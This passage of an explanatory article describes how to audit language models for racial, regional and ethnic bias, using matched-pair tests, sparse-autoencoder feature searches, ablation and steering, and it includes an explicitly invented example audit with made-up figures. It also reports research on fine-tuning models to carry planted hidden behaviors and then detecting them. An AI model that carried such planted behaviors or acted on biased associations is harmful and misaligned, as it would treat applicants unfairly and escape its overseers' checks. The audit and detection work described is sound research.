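The edit also worked when something other than a name signaled race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favored candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. The edit left gaps of 2.2 points and 1 point in the other direction. The colleges also differ in prestige, but a direction built from race in unrelated scenarios would be unlikely to remove an effect of prestige.

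This is the strongest evidence that models use a racial representation in decisions that look fair in a simpler test. The gaps appeared on realistic inputs, and removing the representation closed them, whereas removing race features hardly narrowed the gaps in clinical notes. However, the study doesn't identify which association produced the gaps. The models favored Black candidates, so the gaps did not come from an association between Black applicants and lower competence. The models may have learned to favor disadvantaged groups during the second round of training, but the study doesn't test this.

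Gemma-3 12B is also the main model in the mortgage study, where steering toward the Black average led to denials. From that result, an auditor would have expected the model to disfavor Black candidates in hiring, but it favored them. Both findings can be correct because the tasks differ, but a steering result on one task is evidently a poor predictor of which group the model actually favors on another.

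The direction of a gap can also depend on the country and the groups compared. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. Most of the résumés differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies they listed. The models could identify a candidate's ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly. When they compared or scored candidates, they tended to favor details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and Malay and Indian women often ranked lowest. The study looked only at outputs, so it can't show whether the models relied on an internal representation of ethnicity or reacted to the hobbies and languages themselves.

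Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict which models would become biased before adding the realistic details. They used attribution patching to find the SAE features that most influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features among these features seemed to develop larger gaps later. But the researchers had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they warn that the pattern could come from cherry-picking. They got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail.

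## How would an audit combine these methods?

Karvonen and Marks's warning about cherry-picking applies to any audit that searches thousands of features. An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing the tests in advance and holding back some of the data until the end. The following audit, including all its results, is invented to show how.

An employer wants to use an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, but worries that the model associates people from the North with being unreliable. The auditor uses surnames that are common in the North and rare elsewhere to indicate region, because a résumé doesn't reveal an accent.

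### Choosing the claim

The association could be encoded, potent or in use, and the employer cares most about whether it is in use. To support the claim that it is, the auditor has to find a real gap in decisions and show that removing the association narrows that gap.

Before running the model, the auditor writes down the prompts, the surnames, the statistical tests and the smallest effect that would matter. Abdullah X did this for the Chilean surname study, after a pilot with 5,180 prompts. In the pilot, GPT-5.4 Mini gave prestigious universities 16.6 more probability points for elite surnames than for common ones, but its scores for academic applicants differed by only 0.002. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing such results could report either a strong bias or none.

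### Measuring the gap

The auditor writes 2,000 applications and makes two versions of each, one with a northern surname and one with a comparison surname, using 40 surnames of each kind. The model recommends an interview for 58% of the northern versions and 61% of the others. Its answers differ in 180 pairs, favoring the comparison surname in 120 and the northern one in 60. The gap is (120 − 60)/2,000, or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is about √180/2,000, or 0.67 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 4.3. (If the effect varies a lot between surnames, the true uncertainty is larger.)

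Each application also has a version with a rare surname from another region and a version with no name, to test whether the model is reacting to rarity or to the presence of any name. Abdullah X found that Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when their profiles included a surname, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only elite surnames with nameless profiles would have suggested a penalty for elite status. In the invented audit, the model recommends an interview for 61% of applications in each extra version, so the gap is specific to northern surnames.

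### Searching 16,384 features

Next, the auditor runs the applications through an SAE with 16,384 features and looks for features that fire differently on northern and comparison surnames. The search uses only half of the applications and half of the surnames. For each feature, the auditor averages its strength over the applications with each surname, then tests whether the 20 northern averages differ from the 20 comparison averages.

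The auditor records each feature's highest strength at any position from the surname onward, because a feature can matter without firing at the last position. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) studied features chosen for 11 tasks, such as naming a country's language, in GPT-2 and two Gemma models. For about a third of the features, a probe at the last position predicted that ablation would have almost no effect, while gradients predicted a real effect. Nearly all of these features fired only at earlier positions.

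At a 5% significance level, testing 16,384 features would produce about 0.05 × 16,384 = 819 false positives by chance alone. In this audit, 1,150 features pass. If the tests were independent, the number of false positives would have a standard deviation of 28, and 1,150 passes would be strong evidence that some of the associations are real. But features that fire together also tend to pass together, so the number of false positives can vary much more.

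The strictest remedy is to divide 5% by the number of tests and accept only p-values below 0.000003. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects. In a search, it is usually better to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features kept. The standard method, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

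p₍k₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

where q is the highest acceptable rate. It then keeps the k features with the smallest p-values. With q = 10%, keeping 40 features requires the 40th p-value to be at most (40/16,384) × 0.1 = 0.00024. The reasoning is that about 16,384 × 0.00024 = 4 features would fall below this threshold by chance, which is 10% of 40. Suppose the 40th p-value is 0.0002 and no later one is small enough. The auditor keeps 40 features.

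The method's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated ones. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tries an alternative meant for correlated features. It gives each feature a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the label. A classifier is then trained on both, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of features scoring −t or lower estimates how many of those scoring t or higher are false positives.

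In Pythia-70M, 129 of 512 features passed at a 10% false discovery rate for predicting whether a film review was positive. The threshold was a score of 0.158, and the rule implies that no more than 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. The method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. This selection could easily have excluded a feature for an uncommon group of surnames.

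Controlling false discoveries also doesn't show what a feature means. Many of the auditor's 40 features may respond to how northern surnames are spelled, or to the region itself. The auditor therefore runs descriptions of reliable and unreliable workers, with no names, through the model and finds that 12 of the 40 features fire more on the unreliable ones. The 10% false discovery rate applied to the list of 40 and may not hold for these 12, since all the false positives could be among them.

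This is why the auditor held back half of the data. Testing the 12 candidates on new applications and surnames requires a correction for only 12 tests, so the threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Seven of the 12 features meet it. Guo and colleagues split their data similarly, using 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 to measure those features' effects.

### Shuffled surnames and a second dictionary

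To build a null distribution, the auditor shuffles which surnames count as northern and repeats the whole search 1,000 times, including the tests on unreliable workers and on new applications. In 110 of the shuffles, more than 1,150 features pass the first test at the 5% level, so the original count does not show an association. But only 4 shuffles leave seven or more features after all the tests, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. The result could still come from something else that northern surnames share, such as an unusual ending. The auditor could check this by testing surnames from other regions with the same ending.

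The auditor then repeats the search with a second SAE trained from a different random seed, because two such SAEs can share fewer than half of their features. Four of the seven features have a close match in the second SAE that passes the same tests. The auditor leaves the other three out of the main result.

Published dictionaries can differ just as much. Tumurchuluun and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each selected feature matched the output direction of any single word or word piece. In one dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, 46.9% of the selected features had a closer match than 99% of random directions did, compared with only 8.8% in another dictionary for the same model.

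### Ablating the four features

Before ablating anything, the auditor checks that the SAE's features capture the information to be removed. A probe trained on the raw activations to detect northern surnames should also work on the SAE's reconstruction. If it doesn't, the information is in the part of the activation that the SAE misses, and ablating features can't remove it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes such a case, in which ablating features changed a probe's predictions on the reconstruction but barely changed them on the raw activations.

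The auditor ablates all four features, not just the one that responds most to northern surnames. Guo and colleagues illustrate why with an example in which Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical relation to the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the feature ranked 23rd on the same measure raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their wider results were similar. When an ablation had an effect, attribution predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, and probes did so in 17 to 35%. Probes scored so low partly because predicting no change counted as a mistake.

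In the invented audit, the auditor runs the ablation on the 1,000 pairs held out from the search and adds back the part of each activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. The interview rate for northern surnames rises from 58.1% to 60.0%, and the rate for comparison surnames falls from 61.2% to 61.0%. The gap shrinks from 3.1 percentage points to 1.0.

The auditor also ablates 200 random sets of four features that fire about as strongly as the original four and at similar positions. Ablating the original set narrows the gap by 2.1 points, and no random set narrows it by more than 0.8, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. This is good evidence that the four features contribute to the gap in ordinary use. The remaining gap could be due to chance or to information in other features.

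### New tasks and a null result

The auditor has now used the second half of the data both to confirm the features and to test the effect of ablating them, so the final test needs new data. In 2,000 new pairs of applications for delivery jobs, with new surnames and a different prompt, the gap is 2.5 points. Ablating the same four features reduces it to 0.7 points.

The employer also wants to know whether the model will distrust people who write in the northern dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) shows one way to test this. A model writes profiles of two invented people, one who writes in dialect and one in standard German, and makes decisions about them, such as which one gets a job that requires less education. The researchers score each stereotyped decision as +1 and each counter-stereotyped one as −1.

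In our auditor's simpler task, the model rates how believable an employee's excuse for missing a shift is. Each of the 600 excuses has a dialect version and a standard version. The dialect versions score 0.02 standard deviations lower on average, a difference that is not statistically significant.

To test whether the effect is negligible, the auditor uses an equivalence test, as Abdullah X did, with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations chosen in advance. This involves two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −0.10 or lower and one to rule out an effect of 0.10 or higher. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. Suppose the difference between the two versions of an excuse has a standard deviation of 0.6. With 600 pairs, the standard error is 0.6/√600 = 0.024, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.02, so the test succeeds. With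 100 pairs and the same average difference, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.08, and the result would be inconclusive.

The margin should depend on what is at stake. A gap of one percentage point in interview rates would mean 1,000 fewer interviews for every 100,000 northern applicants, so the employer might not accept anything larger. If the model's answers differ in 9% of pairs, the auditor would need about 7,700 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of one point, even if the true gap were zero. The gaps that remained after ablation were measured on only 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, so the auditor can't report that the ablation eliminated the bias.

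### Reference feature atlases

If the feature search had found nothing, the auditor would need to know whether it could have found anything. One check is to fine-tune a copy of the model to mark down certain surnames and see whether the search detects the change. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) tested an audit pipeline with planted behavior like this, though not with bias against a group.

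An SAE trained on one model can't show whether a feature is specific to that model or common to most. Wu and Che therefore trained a shared dictionary, which they call an atlas, on several models at once. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. They built two atlases of 65,536 features each, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, and used each to audit the model it left out.

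The four models in the panel and the audited model all read the same text. Let z be the feature strengths that the atlas computes from the panel's activations, and h the audited model's activation. Wu and Che fit a matrix D so that Dz is as close as possible to h. What remains is

r = h − Dz

and they train a second, smaller SAE on r to describe it. The features in z have labels from the original panel, so the auditor has to interpret only the features in r.

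Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy, or bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in r by how much more each one fired on transcripts with the planted behavior than on ordinary ones. A feature for the planted behavior ranked first in every run. On Mistral, the best such feature averaged 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on Mistral and Llama together.

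The comparison probably favors the atlas. Wu and Che trained the SAE for r on a few hundred transcripts, many of which showed the planted behavior, while the other two dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens, presumably mostly of other text. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would show how much the atlas itself contributes. The task was also easy, since the models showed the planted behavior on every relevant prompt and anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed it.

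Steering against the top six features reduced the planted behavior from 100% to 59% at strength 14, to 5% at 15 and to zero at 16. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic. They don't report steering with random directions of the same length, so some of the drop may come from disrupting the model generally.

They also audited Qwen without planting anything. Compared with neutral transcripts, political ones activated features in r for emergency powers, shutting down media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Steering against these features cut Qwen's refusal rate on political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Answers about unrelated subjects, such as math and recipes, hardly changed. But each measure used only 20 selected prompts, so the figures don't show how often Qwen responds this way in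 general.

Whether a feature seems peculiar to Qwen also depends on which models are in the panel. Wu and Che note that if the panel had included models closer to Qwen, the atlas might have contained the same political features. The atlas also captured only 41% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 27% in Qwen's, so r probably contains a lot that is not unusual.

For a bias audit, the main weakness of r is that it leaves out associations that all the models share. Models trained on similar web text probably share many stereotypes, so an auditor would have to look for those in the atlas itself. Steering with atlas features raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, without making either model refuse harmless ones. Wu and Che also describe a test using prompts that differ only in the group they name, but they didn't run it.

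### What each method can show

The table lists what each method needs, its most typical errors, and the strongest claim it can support without the others.

| Method | What it needs | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Strongest claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-pair output test | Matched inputs and the model's answers | The names also differ in rarity or class | The prompts are too simple or look like a test | The cue changes decisions, for unknown reasons |
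| Embedding association test | Word lists and vectors | Loaded or badly matched words | The association involves words not on the lists | Encoded |
| Probe | Labeled texts and activations | It detects topic, author or style | Too few texts mention the group | Encoded |
| Feature neighborhood | A trained dictionary and activations; labels are optional | A shared template, or chance among thousands of features | The dictionary lacks the concept, or a narrower feature absorbs it | Encoded |
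| Steering | A direction and the ability to change activations | The push is far larger than any natural difference | The push is too weak or at the wrong layer | Potent |
| Feature ablation | A trained dictionary and the ability to change activations | Reconstruction error or general damage | Other features carry the same information | In use, if it narrows a real gap and random features don't |
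| Removing a whole direction | Labeled texts and the ability to change activations | It also removes related information, such as occupation | Later layers rebuild the information | In use, under the same condition |

### Who can run such an audit?

The employer in the example can run every step because the model is open-weight. Auditors of closed models usually have much less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations or probabilities. White-box access is full access to the system, including its activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box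 access.

With black-box access, our auditor could measure the gap in interview rates, repeat the measurement on new tasks and test for equivalence. With permission to read activations, the auditor could also use probes and run the feature search, but ablation and steering require changing activations while the model runs. If no public dictionary exists for the model, the auditor would need enough activations to train two. The four collections that Tumurchuluun and colleagues used were trained on between 800 million and 5.8 billion tokens.

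As a partial workaround, an auditor can use an open model to analyze a closed model's text. Jiang and colleagues ran the answers of ten frontier models through Llama 3.3 70B and compared which SAE features fired. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the other nine. An auditor could use the same method to compare a closed model's written reasons for rejecting northern applicants with its reasons for rejecting others. This could reveal patterns in what the model writes, but not associations that don't appear in its text.

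Casper and colleagues (2024) argue for white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* because it lets auditors run stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. But developers have security reasons to limit who can reach a model's internals.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee them access to activations. One compromise is a clean room, an isolated environment where auditors can analyze sensitive information with less risk of exposing it. For an audit like the invented one, the auditor could bring in the matched pairs and the code, and take out only the gaps, p-values and ablation results.
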